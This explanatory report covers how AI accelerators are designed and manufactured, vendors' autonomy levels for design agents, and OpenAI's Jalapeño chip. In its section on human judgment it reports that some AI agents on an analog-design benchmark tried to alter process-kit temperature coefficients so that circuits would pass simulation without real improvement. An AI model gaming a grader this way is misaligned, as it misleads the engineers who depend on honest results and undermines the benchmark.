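# How much human judgment remains in designing and producing AI hardware

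## How an AI chip is designed and made

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, mainly the multiplication of large matrices. NVIDIA's graphics processors are the best-known examples, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI now have their own accelerators. AMD's MI455X has 320 billion transistors on twelve logic dies (a die is a single piece of a silicon wafer), according to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026). Nobody could draw or check a design that large by hand, so software does most of the drawing. Highly automated factories do most of the manufacturing, and people make choices at many points in both stages.

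Several companies divide the work of designing and making an AI chip. A chip company decides what the chip is for and designs it, sometimes with a partner. It licenses its electronic design automation (EDA) software mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. This software turns a description of the chip into a layout and checks the result. A foundry, most often TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures the silicon on machines bought from equipment makers. Memory companies such as SK hynix and Samsung supply the memory, and a packager joins it to the logic. OpenAI (2026) reported that its own team designed its first accelerator, Jalapeño, while Broadcom handled the silicon implementation and networking, and Celestica contributed the boards and racks.

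Wong and colleagues count thirteen stages from the start of design to volume production. The stages overlap, and engineers return to earlier ones when they find problems. If testing reveals a bug, they go back to the code, and if the layout makes a signal arrive too late, they may have to change the logic.

### From workload to code

Design starts from a workload, the programs the chip will have to run. For OpenAI's Jalapeño, these were language models answering users' requests. Managers at the chip company use the workload, the competition and the budget to set targets for power, performance and area (PPA), which designers trade against each other. Area matters largely because of cost, since a bigger die uses more of an expensive wafer. Architects then decide the main structure, such as how wide to make the matrix engines and how much memory to keep on the die, by simulating many combinations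 of sizes and bandwidths and comparing the results. They produce a specification and a rough map of the die. This seems to have taken OpenAI about half a year. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) dates the first hiring to mid-2024, and the timeline in ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) places an architecture concept late that year.

Design engineers turn the specification into register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what a digital circuit does in each clock cycle. Registers store values and update them at every tick of the clock, and the logic between registers computes the new values. Because that logic has to finish before the next tick, the slowest path anywhere on the chip limits the whole chip's speed. At 5 gigahertz, a tick comes every 0.2 nanoseconds. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20–30% of the RTL in most large designs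 is custom work, and the rest comes from earlier chips or from licensed blocks such as Arm's processor cores.

In functional verification, engineers check that the RTL code does what the specification requires. They run it in a simulator with millions of random but legal inputs and compare its outputs with a reference model's. For critical blocks they also use formal verification, in which software either proves that a property holds for every possible input or produces a counterexample. Large arithmetic blocks are too complex for this software, so engineers rely on simulation for those. Coverage figures show which lines of code and scenarios the tests have exercised. The first 90% of the test cases go quickly, but the rest can take weeks and require specially written tests.

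Verification takes more labour than any other part of design. Wong and colleagues put it at up to 70% of project effort, depending on the chip, and Zang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Dawn of Agentic EDA*, put it at over 60% of the design cycle. It ends when the team freezes the RTL, after which only bug fixes are allowed. Major changes can continue until the day of the freeze, as ServeTheHome reports they did for Jalapeño. Meanwhile, software engineers load the RTL onto emulators, arrays of reprogrammable chips that run it about a thousand times faster than a simulator. This lets them start an operating system on the design months before the first chips are made.

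### From code to layout

Logic synthesis translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of the circuit's components and the connections between them. The components are standard cells, small pre-designed logic elements used to build digital chips. They fit together in rows, and each logic function comes in several versions because a stronger cell can drive more inputs but leaks more power. A library for TSMC's 2-nanometre process (the figure names a process generation and is no longer a measurement) holds tens of thousands of cells. An EDA program chooses cells to balance speed against area and power. A second program then proves that the netlist and the RTL are logically equivalent, to catch any errors made by the first.

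Designers work from a process design kit (PDK), a confidential package of rules, models and libraries that a foundry gives them for one manufacturing process. Design often begins before the process is finished. Version 0.1 of a kit is based only on simulation. Most chip design starts around version 0.5, once the foundry has data from early test chips, and production designs use version 1.0.

Physical design engineers, at the chip company or its partner, turn the netlist into a physical layout. They begin with a floorplan, which arranges the chip's large blocks on the silicon, and a grid of power wires. Placement software then positions millions of standard cells in rows. Other tools build the tree of wires that carries the clock signal to every register at nearly the same moment, and route the remaining connections through as many as 19 layers of metal. Engineers also add test circuits at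 this stage, because nobody could examine the inside of the finished chip without them. After each major step, the software recalculates the timing, swaps cells for larger or smaller ones and tries again.

Signoff is the final set of checks and the decision that a design has passed them. Software checks the layout against the foundry's geometric rules, whose manual can exceed 1,000 pages, and confirms that the drawn wires match the netlist. It also calculates whether every signal arrives on time and every transistor gets enough voltage, at high and low temperatures and in chips that turn out faster or slower than normal. The company then exports the layout as a GDSII file, the standard format for finished chip designs, and releases it for manufacture. This release is called tape-out, a name that dates from the use of magnetic tape.

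Companies tend to quote one duration for this whole stretch, and the number depends on when they start counting. OpenAI counts nine months for Jalapeño from "initial design" to tape-out, and ServeTheHome gives the starting point as the first RTL. Shan and colleagues count from the hiring of the team and get about 16 months. Both figures are shorter than the one and a half to two years that Tom's Hardware gives as typical for a custom chip from scratch. Synopsys' *Creating an AI Accelerator Chip in 18 Months with Neuchips* compares Neuchips' 18 months and about 30 engineers with a norm of three to four years and more than 100 engineers. Synopsys sold Neuchips its tools, so it had a reason to set the norm high.

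### Why analog circuits take a different route

Software can lay out digital circuits on this scale because a digital signal has only two meaningful values. Each cell's output must settle clearly high or low in time, and the next gate removes small voltage errors. A library supplier can therefore tabulate each cell's delay and power once, and software can then combine millions of copies without simulating the transistors inside them.

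An analog circuit works with a continuous range of voltages. Every accelerator needs some analog circuits, such as the one that generates the clock and the receivers that recover bits from a faint signal on a fast link. Their noise, gain and speed depend on the exact dimensions of individual transistors, on how closely neighbouring transistors match, and on stray capacitance in the wires. Improving one property usually worsens another. An engineer commonly chooses a circuit, sizes its transistors and simulates it in SPICE, a program that computes voltages and currents over time. After the layout is drawn, the circuit is simulated again with the effects of the wires included. Foundry kits help by providing parameterised cells, which redraw a transistor when the designer changes its dimensions. The finished analog block goes into the floorplan as a single unit, and the digital tools arrange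 the digital circuits around it.

### From layout to packaged chip

After tape-out, the foundry or a specialist mask shop makes the masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. Lithography blurs fine shapes, so software first distorts the patterns so that they print correctly. Electron beams then write the plates. In a 2020 industry survey published by SPIE, the optics society, the average writing time on multi-beam machines was 12.14 hours. In the previous year's survey, reported by Semiconductor Engineering, the average turnaround for masks in the 7-to-11-nanometre range was 11 days. Both figures are old, and masks for today's processes may well take longer. A full set for an advanced process costs tens of millions of dollars, which is one reason so much checking comes before tape-out.

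The foundry builds up the circuits on silicon wafers layer by layer. Machines deposit a film, print a pattern on it with light, etch part of it away, and repeat this with many variations. AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update* predicted that TSMC's 3-nanometre process would take well over 1,000 steps, and the research firm SemiAnalysis expected 30–35 exposures with extreme-ultraviolet light on each wafer. Every step has a process recipe, which specifies the gases, pressure, power, temperature and time. Even a foundry's closest customers never see its recipes. During production, control software adjusts settings between batches and flags excursions, in which a process drifts or jumps outside its limits.

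Estimates of how long a wafer takes to process vary. The trade site EMSNow gives an average of about 12 weeks, and 14–20 weeks for advanced processes. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives a typical figure of 120 days at 2 nanometres. Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry, is aiming for 50 days. Wong and colleagues give three to four months for fabrication in one passage and 8–12 weeks from tape-out to first silicon in another. The 8–12 week estimate looks optimistic for an advanced process, though customers can pay for priority batches, or "hot lots", that save several weeks.

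Machines from firms such as Teradyne and Advantest then apply thousands of electrical test patterns to the chips. The share of manufactured chips that work is called the yield. A chip with a fault in one of many identical cores may still be sellable with that core switched off, and NVIDIA almost never sells a graphics processor with every processing block enabled. Manufacturers also run packaged chips hot, typically for 72 to 168 hours, so that weak ones fail before they reach a customer.

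The memory comes from separate factories. According to SemiAnalysis, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of eight or twelve layers of memory on top of a logic die. Memory makers etch holes through the silicon and fill them with copper, form solder bumps, grind the wafer thin from the back, then stack the dies, bond them and encase the stack (Hsu, 2025). TweakTown reported a 2024 estimate by the market researcher TrendForce that the whole cycle takes more than six months. So unless there is memory in stock, it has to enter production before the logic chip it will serve.

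Logic dies and memory stacks are usually joined using CoWoS, TSMC's packaging method. SemiAnalysis explains that the packager sets them on an interposer, a slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them, and then attaches the interposer to a substrate that connects to the circuit board. TrendForce describes rival methods from Intel and from ASE, a Taiwanese packaging company. For chips in general, the components trade association ECIA allows four to eight weeks for final assembly and test.

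### First silicon and volume production

In bring-up, the chip company's engineers power the first packaged chips on test boards, probe the signals, load the software that colleagues prepared on emulators, and look for faults. A first chip sometimes does not start at all, but bring-up can also go very well. Microsoft's *Maia 200* (2026), the company's announcement of its accelerator, reports that AI models were running within days of the first packaged part's arrival. Shan and colleagues write that Jalapeño had undergone three months of bring-up by August 2026, although ServeTheHome's timeline has OpenAI's Codex running on the chip early in the year.

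The first chips made from a new design are labeled A0 and rarely go into production. If they have a fault, the company orders a respin, a corrected version of the chip. A minor revision (A0 to A1) typically changes only some of the metal wiring, and engineers can test the repair beforehand by rewiring a finished chip with a focused beam of ions. A major revision (A0 to B0) goes back through design and verification and usually needs a full new set of masks. Either way, the factory has to process new wafers, which adds months. Revisions can also improve a chip's performance. Jalapeño's B0 version, which was in the factory in August 2026, has about 25% better performance per watt than A0.

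Volume production starts once a version has qualified and enough of the chips work. According to Futurum's *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*, getting from tape-out to commercial yield takes three to six months on mature processes and about a year on advanced ones. NVIDIA's Rubin processor roughly fits this timeline. Its packaged design taped out in October 2025, according to Shan and colleagues. Williams reported in *Nvidia Vera Rubin GPU samples ship to customers ahead of 2026 ramp* that the first customer samples had shipped by early 2026. In May, NVIDIA (2026) announced a production ramp across more than 350 factories in 30 countries, with shipments to start in the fall.

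Jalapeño taped out a month after Rubin. In August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reported that production qualification was still under way and that the first deployment was planned for the end of 2026. Shan and colleagues expect most of the output in late 2027. The programme will therefore take about two and a half years from first hiring to first use, including the record nine months of design. This is not much less than the three years from concept to shipment that Ishimaru, writing about Rapidus's plans, gives as the norm for a dedicated chip. Negele's *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* studies the period from tape-out to mass production because its length affects how soon better chips can speed up AI development.

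### Automation before machine learning

In the 1960s and 1970s, engineers drew circuits on graph paper. Technicians copied each layer onto Rubylith, a red film on a clear backing, and cut out the pattern with knives. One slip of the blade could ruin weeks of work. The pattern was then reduced photographically by up to a hundred times to make a mask. Chips up to Intel's 8080 processor were made this way.

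The knives used to cut layout sheets were the first tools that computers replaced. In 1971 Calma supplied Intel with a system for digitising and editing layouts on a minicomputer, and in 1978 it released GDS II, whose file format the industry still uses. People still decided where every shape went, but they could now correct a mistake without cutting a new sheet. In 1981 three new firms, Daisy, Mentor Graphics and Valid, brought circuit diagrams and simulation to the computer as well.

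With synthesis, engineers could describe what a circuit should do and let software choose the individual gates. Zang and colleagues trace the algorithms to the early 1980s, and Synopsys released the first commercial tool, Design Compiler, in 1987. Automatic place-and-route software chose the positions of the cells and the paths of the wires. Cadence, formed in 1988, became the leading supplier of this software. One method from that period, simulated annealing, makes random changes to an arrangement and accepts fewer of the changes that make it worse as it runs.

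Companies used the savings to build bigger chips. Designs grew from thousands of hand-placed transistors to billions, and the demand for engineers grew with them. Wong and colleagues estimate annual growth at roughly 50% for chip complexity but only about 20% for design productivity, and they name verification engineers as the fastest-growing job category in chip development. According to Zang and colleagues, design tools began using machine learning around 2018, at first to predict wiring congestion and place blocks. More recently, machine learning has taken the form of agents, AI models that plan, run the design tools, read the results and try again over many steps.

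## What counts as human judgment

People use judgment when they have to choose and the goal, the evidence or the test of success isn't fully specified. In chip projects, all three are partly open. Targets for power, performance and area rarely settle whether 3% more speed is worth 5% more power. A verification team has to freeze its RTL while some scenarios remain untested, so someone decides that the evidence is good enough.

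Tests of success can have gaps that people notice only after a failure. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) sets AI agents circuit-design tasks and grades the results by simulation. A review found that some agents had tried to alter the temperature coefficients in the process design kit, which changes the simulated physics without improving the circuit. The benchmark's developers then tightened the checks and passed only the submitted circuit to the grader. Even an honest result can depend on the choice of test. For *Analog-DB*, an open database of analog circuits, Noori Zadeh and Elamien (2026) simulated 23 combinations of voltage regulator and process kit. All 23 met their own recorded specifications, but only 10 met a common standard for their class of circuit.

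### Search, skill and responsibility

Search under a fixed goal is a different activity. An optimiser might look for the design with the lowest value of

cost = a × power + b × delay + c × area

where someone has already chosen the weights a, b and c. Arithmetic then ranks any two designs, and software can compare millions. The weights themselves are a matter of judgment. Suppose one layout uses 10% less power and another is 5% faster. The low-power layout wins if saving 1% of power is worth more than gaining 0.5% of speed, and a company that is short of electricity will answer that differently from one that is short of chips.

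People also search, as when an engineer reruns the same flow with forty settings and keeps the fastest result. Software can exercise judgment in this sense when its instructions leave a choice open, for example when an agent receives a vague specification and picks a circuit structure.

The difference between judgment and search matters in practice, even though an engineer's judgment may just be search under a goal that nobody wrote down. A conventional optimiser cannot start until someone writes the goal down, and it will optimise for a badly written goal as thoroughly as for a good one. The distinction is less clear for language models, which can often infer an unwritten goal from context.

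Manual skill is the ability to carry out a choice. The technicians who cut Rubylith needed steady hands, but the drawing determined where they cut. Bring-up requires judgment to decide which signal to probe and manual skill to land the probe on a fine wire.

Legal responsibility falls on whoever signs the order or contract, whether or not they looked at the evidence. In the Synopsys article *How AI is Supercharging Chip Design Workflows*, Krishnamoorthy (2025) acknowledges that engineers are asking who should be responsible for decisions made by AI. A company could settle the question by naming someone to sign, but that person might sign without judging anything.

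### Three measures

Hours of human labour are the easiest thing to measure because companies already track them, but they are a poor guide to judgment because so much design work is repetitive. Cadence's *You'll Still Do the Work—You Just Won't Do the Boring Part* (2026), a blog post for engineers, describes someone editing the same constraint file for the 40th time and copying results into a tracker that nobody reads. Automating those chores would save many hours but remove almost no judgment. Architects, by contrast, might settle the size of a chip's memory in one afternoon, and that choice can decide whether the chip sells.

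An intervention is a change a person makes to the course of a run while it is under way. Counting interventions suits experiments with AI agents, because a log can record every human message. But a reminder to save a file counts as much as a change of architecture. The count also falls when people write longer instructions beforehand, or when they discard the runs that went wrong and report the one that went well.

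Dependence is how much worse or more expensive the result would be without the person. This comes closest to what most people want to know when they ask whether engineers are still needed, but it is the hardest of the three to measure because someone has to do the same work with and without the person. The equipment maker Lam Research did this for a simulated etching problem, comparing what engineers and algorithms spent on it, but few companies would pay to develop a whole AI chip twice. The answer also depends on who or what takes the person's place, which could be nobody, a junior colleague or next year's AI model. Dependence also covers more than judgment, since a project can depend on someone only because nobody else is authorised to sign for it.

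### Hard cases

An engineer might spend time reviewing every design an agent submits and approve them all unchanged. Her work would add to the hours of human review but not to the number of interventions. She is using judgment only if she would stop a bad design; otherwise, the agent would do equally well without her. If every design so far has been good, no one can tell from her record whether she would. Her employer could find out by slipping in designs with known faults and counting how many she catches.

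An agent can also finish a run with no interventions and still rely heavily on an expert. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026), a study of agents designing analog circuits, one block needed no interventions, but the agent had a reference based on the researchers' own earlier design. A one-page guideline on which circuit structure to use and which transistors have to match may likewise contain most of the judgment in a small design. Repeating the run without the page would show how much the agent depends on it. The expert who wrote the page is needed again only when its advice no longer fits, for example on a new manufacturing process.

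Ordinary chip design routinely uses stored judgment. A rule deck puts a foundry's geometric rules in a form that software can check. Each minimum spacing between wires reflects a decision about how many failures to accept in return for tighter packing. Cell libraries also contain past decisions about which cells are worth offering, and test suites contain past decisions about where bugs are likely. In conventional design, engineers review the work as it passes from one stage to the next, according to the survey *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026). A stored check can do part of this review, such as rejecting a netlist that is not equivalent to the RTL.

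Noori Zadeh and Elamien built their database partly so that agents could use knowledge of this kind. It holds circuit structures, reusable test set-ups and machine-readable datasheets. In a supervised trial, a coding agent using these materials sized the amplifiers for a medical-type sensor circuit. It also found four data-entry errors and a missing feedback loop, which a method limited to choosing sizes did not repair.

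Whether stored judgment counts as remaining human judgment depends on the time period. If all of a foundry's process engineers left tonight, tomorrow's layout checks would run as usual, but no one would be there to write the rules for the next process, unless software could write them. An estimate of dependence on human judgment therefore needs a time span, because dependence could be close to zero over a week and very large over a process generation.

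A veto can be valuable even if nobody has ever used it, though it then adds nothing to a count of interventions and may add very little to a count of hours. Suppose a final review would stop one design in fifty because of a fatal flaw, and each such design would waste $40 million on masks and wafers. The review is then worth an average of $800,000 per tape-out, yet the company has about a two-in-three chance of getting through twenty tape-outs without using the veto. The veto may also lead engineers to fix problems before the review, because they expect a strict reviewer. But a veto can also go unused because the reviewer has too little time or knowledge to spot a flaw, in which case it is worth nothing.

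### Inside the loop, supervising and outside the loop

The loop is the agent's cycle of trying, checking and trying again. A person is inside it if the next round cannot start without their decision. A supervisor lets the agent run, checks on it occasionally, and can stop or redirect it. A person outside the loop sets the specification and acceptance criteria beforehand and looks at the result afterwards.

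The boundaries are not sharp. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* places the human outside the loop and has a second AI agent supervise, but the human still reviews problems that this agent escalates. Vendors use the terms more loosely. In *How AgentEngineer Technology Will Transform Engineering Workflows*, Synopsys's chief executive, Ghazi (2025), says humans must always be "in the loop", but the role he describes is supervision, in which engineers set requirements and monitor progress at predefined checkpoints.

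Whether a person is inside or outside the loop is also a poor guide to how much they decide. For example, the person inside may only press a button to continue, after someone outside has chosen the architecture.

### The industry's autonomy levels

Ghazi's article sets out five levels of AI capability, L1 to L5, modelled on the levels used for driver assistance in cars. Cadence's *Understanding Agentic AI and Its Future in Autonomous Design* (2025) also compares the company's own five levels to those of self-driving cars.

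| Level | Synopsys | Cadence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An assistant writes scripts and design files | Machine learning optimises a design task |
| 2 | Each agent handles one task, and an engineer coordinates them | A chat assistant answers questions and writes scripts |
| 3 | Several agents coordinate across a workflow | A reasoning model plans, acts and evaluates the result |
| 4 | The system assesses its own results and changes the workflow | Connected agents work across several tools |
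| 5 | An engineer enters a specification and the system creates a whole subsystem | One designer builds an entire system on a chip with minimal intervention |

The same level number can mean different things on different scales. A chat assistant is at level 1 on Synopsys's scale and level 2 on Cadence's. Zang and colleagues' scale runs from L0 to L4. At L4, AI runs the whole flow and a person defines the intent, which is roughly what the vendors mean by level 5. *From Pragmas to Partners* (2026) has a scale for high-level synthesis, in which software turns a program in a language such as C into RTL. An L5 system on that scale would also improve the design tools themselves. In February 2026, the paper placed current systems mainly at L1 and L2.

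Synopsys has moved up its own scale quickly. In October 2025, Krishnamoorthy wrote that the technology was at L1. At a conference the following March, Synopsys (2026) demonstrated what it called the industry's first L4 workflow, which generates RTL from a specification, writes tests for it and runs them repeatedly until the RTL meets its targets. Nenni (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Future of Engineering*, reported from the same conference that L5 was still at an early "pathfinding" stage.

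Krishnamoorthy had associated the word "autopilot" with L5, but by September 2026 Synopsys was using it as a product name. According to the announcement in Design & Reuse, *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents*, agents on the Synopsys Autopilot platform can carry out complete engineering workflows, drawing on stored engineering knowledge, reusable skills and a persistent memory. Much of their independence therefore depends on judgment that people exercised earlier. Downing (2026), in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, counted seven specialised agents and reported that general availability was due by the end of the year. The agents have configurable checkpoints (Design & Reuse, *Inside Synopsys’ AgentEngineer*), so customers could run the same product with very different amounts of human review.

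At the 2026 Computex trade show, Cadence (2026) announced that its ChipStack agent had reached "Level-5 autonomy". NVIDIA supplied the AI models and a sandbox that restricts what the agent can access, and also uses the agent on its own designs. Cadence and NVIDIA used "Level-5 autonomy" to mean that the agent can carry a design or verification job through many rounds without step-by-step prompts. It reads intermediate results, chooses the next action and continues until it meets the goal. Engineers can still "inspect, guide and collaborate as needed". About a month later, Cadence told engineers in a blog post that architecture, trade-offs and anything affecting tape-out should still require their review, and called the arrangement "supervised autonomy".

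This is narrower than Cadence's earlier definition. Digital Engineering's *Cadence Agentic AI Reduces SoC/System Engineering Time* (2025) described Level 5 as the goal of letting a single designer build an entire system on a chip. ChipStack writes and verifies RTL, while separate Cadence agents handle physical layout and analog circuits. Nenni's account of the Synopsys keynote describes managers as enthusiastic about agents and many engineers as worried about their jobs. This difference may explain why vendors, including Cadence, advertise full autonomy while promising engineers control.

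### Judgment or labour?

The scales mostly record who coordinates the steps of a job, which overlaps with judgment. For example, an agent that decides which of several failed tests to pursue is using incomplete evidence to make a choice that engineers used to make. Ghazi expects the engineer's role at L5 to shift from "decision making to decision validation". That would be a real transfer of judgment if validation became a formality, but much less would have changed if engineers continued to find and reject bad decisions.

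Vendors' published results mostly measure labour and time. Synopsys reported that its L4 workflow doubled productivity, and both Synopsys and Cadence advertise large verification speed-ups. The "fully autonomous" verification agent that Synopsys (2026) showed in July replaces weeks of manual work, but it derives its goals from the specification, the design, existing tests and users' inputs. Cadence's blog post describes engineers as keeping the same responsibilities but dividing their hours differently. If an engineer spends 38 hours a week on reruns and two on decisions, automating the reruns cuts their labour by 95% without reducing the amount of judgment they exercise.

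*LLMs in Digital EDA* (2026), a review of 46 papers, rates autonomy by how far agents control the workflow and separately rates how well people can trace the origin of a decision. Neither rating measures how much the results depend on engineers' judgment. To measure that, a company would have to run the same agent on the same designs with and without engineers at the checkpoints, then compare the faults, the cost and the quality of the chips.

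The comparison with cars also makes the remaining human role look smaller than it is. Cadence points out that a person sets the destination even in a fully self-driving car, but that takes only a few seconds. The equivalent for an AI chip is predicting what customers will want to run in two or three years and deciding what to build for them. A level 5 agent starts work only after someone has done this.

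## Deciding what chip to build

A company makes the most important choices about an AI chip before there is any code or layout for software to improve. It has to forecast what customers will want to run, decide how far to specialise the chip and what to leave out, and divide silicon and electricity between arithmetic, memory and communication. Later work can make a block of the chip 10% smaller, but it can rarely make up for too little memory to run the models customers want.

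Specialised chips are more efficient but less flexible. According to slides from Stanford's parallel-computing course CS149 (2025), a graphics processor is about 10 times as efficient as an ordinary processor, Google's TPU accelerator about 20 times, and a chip hard-wired for one task 100 to 1,000 times. The hard-wired chip cannot be reprogrammed and costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars to create. A company that builds one for one kind of neural network loses most of that money if researchers move on to another kind.

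Training a model and running it for users (inference) also favour different hardware. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, explained the difference on a podcast that OpenAI (2025) published in October 2025. Training chips need more computing power and stronger networks, while inference chips need more memory, and faster access to it, relative to their arithmetic. This is because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. That puts a rough ceiling on speed:

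tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A chip can do more computation with each weight it reads by serving many users at once. OpenAI's Jalapeño, for example, can perform 13.4 quadrillion operations and read 15.4 trillion bytes per second, or about 870 operations per byte. A 4-bit weight occupies half a byte and takes part in two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so one user's request requires only four operations per byte. If a model uses every weight for every token, the chip needs roughly 220 simultaneous requests to keep its arithmetic units busy. An architect who expects fewer requests should probably put fewer arithmetic units on the die.

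The number format matters because a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so its area grows with the square of the numbers' width in bits. Podcast Digest's *Chip design from the bottom up*, a summary of an interview with the chip designer Reiner Pope, calls this the whole reason low-precision arithmetic has worked so well for neural networks. Halving the width should allow four times as much arithmetic in the same area, although on NVIDIA's B300, going from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers allows three times as much. But four bits can represent only sixteen values, so the architect has to guess whether researchers will be able to run future models accurately with so few.

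Die size is a compromise between speed and yield. Data travels faster within one die than between two, but a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. If a process left 0.1 randomly scattered defects per square centimetre (a figure chosen for illustration), about 67% of 4 cm² dies would be free of defects but only 45% of 8 cm² dies.

### Why these choices resist automation

Demand is hard to predict, even for companies that create much of it. Shan and colleagues describe three eras of language models, based on knowledge, reasoning and now agents, with the ratio of input to output tokens changing significantly from one to the next. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, recalled on the podcast that the company told chip start-ups around 2017 what shape of model to expect, and many did not listen. He also said it was far from obvious then which accelerators would lead five or ten years later.

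Feedback is also slow. Layout software can measure within hours whether a change shortened the wires, but architects wait years to see whether customers want their chip. By then they have usually committed to its successor. In August 2026, OpenAI described its second-generation chip as "deep in development" and a third as taking shape, although it had not yet deployed the first, Jalapeño. Its architects could learn from lab tests of Jalapeño but not from how it handled real traffic.

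There are also few examples to learn from. A company may design one accelerator every year or two, and each succeeds or fails for several reasons at once. Shan and colleagues contrast Jalapeño with the custom-chip programmes at Meta and Microsoft, which in their view have made little progress despite a much longer effort. Even if they are right, the comparison doesn't show whether architecture, software or management made the difference.

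### What machines can already explore

Once people have fixed the workload and the budget, software can search the remaining options. Ten design parameters with four settings each give more than a million combinations, and a simulator can score far more of these than a team could discuss. The quality of the search depends on the simulator's accuracy. OpenAI's simulator, nicknamed "chilisim", matches hardware measurements to within 5%, according to Shan and colleagues. That is accurate enough to reject a poor design, but it may not be enough to choose between two designs that differ by 2%, unless the simulator errs in the same direction on both.

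AI models can also propose new mechanisms. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built ArchAgent on AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. They used ArchAgent to design cache replacement policies, the rules by which a processor decides what to discard when its fast local memory is full. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* reports that ArchAgent took two days to find a policy that beat the previous best by 5.3% on Google's multi-core workloads. On an older single-core benchmark that researchers had already heavily optimized for, it took 18 days to find a 0.9% improvement.

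Sagar Karandikar, one of the researchers, called the result a "first sign of life" that language models can design new logic and not just adjust parameters. He also said people still provided a lot of guidance, mostly by thinking up ideas for the model to develop. The problem suited a machine unusually well because researchers had held design championships for cache policies, so agreed workloads, a simulator and a score already existed.

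Karandikar's group has since built a more general framework. Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *CHIA*, describe how an architect can use it to improve a hardware module:

1. The architect supplies an existing design to beat, a written specification and a set of tests.
2. An agent writes new RTL to match the specification, in a container that prevents it from copying the existing design.
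3. Simulators run the tests, and reprogrammable chips run the longer benchmarks.
4. An evaluator program compares the performance with a threshold and sends the agent back to work if it falls short.

In one case study, agents added features to BOOM, an open-source processor. The modified processor ran faster, met or improved on its limits for clock frequency and area, and correctly executed a benchmark suite of more than 25 trillion instructions. In another, agents adjusted a fast simulator until it matched the RTL, which could make later searches more reliable. The agents did substantial design work, but in the module example the architect had already decided which module to improve and by how much. BOOM is also a general-purpose processor whose architecture was settled years ago.

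### The choices behind Jalapeño

OpenAI began by asking what hardware it would build if the main job were to serve language models, especially interactive agents. According to ServeTheHome's report from the Hot Chips conference, its designers judged designs by the time until a user receives the last token and by the number of tokens per joule of energy. Shan and colleagues say the second measure was chosen because OpenAI is short of electricity for its data centres, not money or floor space.

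The main choices that the designers and outside analysts have described are as follows.

| Decision | OpenAI's choice | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Inference for language models from any developer | OpenAI still needs other chips for training |
| Types of chip | One chip for every phase of a request | Chips tuned to one phase can be more efficient |
| Number format | MXFP formats, in which blocks of low-precision numbers share a scale factor | Less precise arithmetic |
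| Matrix engine | An array that also handles small matrices | Large arrays reuse data more |
| Memory inside the cores | A cache that fetches data automatically | Less predictable timing |
| Main memory | 216 GiB of HBM4, the newest generation | Few companies had used it before |
| Compute die | One die of the largest printable size | Lower yield than smaller dies |
| Network | Up to 2,048 chips in one connected system | About 10% of the system's cost |

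OpenAI's decision to build a single type of chip surprised Shan and colleagues, because NVIDIA's and AMD's processors benefit from splitting the two phases of a request between separate pools of chips. In the first phase (prefill), the chip processes the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second (decode), it generates the answer token by token, which mainly requires memory bandwidth. With separate pools, one sits idle whenever the mix of requests changes. OpenAI's designers preferred a balanced chip that switches off the blocks a phase does not need. Splitting can still be better when demand is large and steady, so they were partly betting that demand would keep shifting.

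The matrix engine is a systolic array, a grid of arithmetic units through which data flows in step. The weights stay in place while the inputs stream past, as in Google's TPU. A large grid is efficient when it is full, but many matrices do not fit it exactly. A 192-column matrix, for example, needs two passes on a 128-column grid and leaves a quarter of the capacity unused, while on a 32-column grid it needs six full passes.

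OpenAI also tried to keep data close to where the chip uses it. Each slice of the cores has fast access to its own slice of the memory, and a dedicated network combines their results. Jalapeño's cores use a cache, whereas most other accelerators use a scratchpad, a local memory that the program fills explicitly. The cache avoids some fixed delays but requires the hardware to fetch data before the program needs it. The analysis firm TechInsights reported in a commentary on the Hot Chips talk that OpenAI uses Codex, its coding agent, to find fetching patterns that work for each size of matrix. The architecture therefore relies on AI to do programming that people would find tedious. OpenAI took that risk knowing more than most chip companies could about what the next models would be able to do.

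The compute die is close in size to those in training processors. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeno inference processor* suggests that the companies may have avoided splitting it to reduce delays. To limit the loss of yield, the designers allowed chips with some faulty cores or memory channels to be sold or used. They also included a larger network than today's models require, which Shan and colleagues consider worth the expense because future models might have 10–20 trillion parameters or process 2–4 million tokens at once.

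Early results favour these choices. On three openly available models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt of rated chip power as NVIDIA's GB200 or GB300. Shan and colleagues, who watched some of the runs in OpenAI's lab, think NVIDIA's newer Rubin is a fairer comparison. Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt than Rubin but almost the same number per dollar, even though Rubin used a technique for predicting several tokens at once and Jalapeño did not. Each run had a single prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000, so the tests did not cover the workload OpenAI cared about most, which is agents working over many turns with long contexts.

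### What AI contributed to Jalapeño

AI's best-documented contribution to the chip itself is to its arithmetic circuits. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI assistance had reduced the area of the matrix engine by 10% and that of the SIMD units, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, by 8%. The redesigned blocks were also faster and used less power than the initial versions. OpenAI did not specify the voltage, temperature and manufacturing conditions for this comparison. The percentage saving on the whole chip is smaller. If the matrix engine filled a third of the die, a 10% cut would free about 3% of the die.

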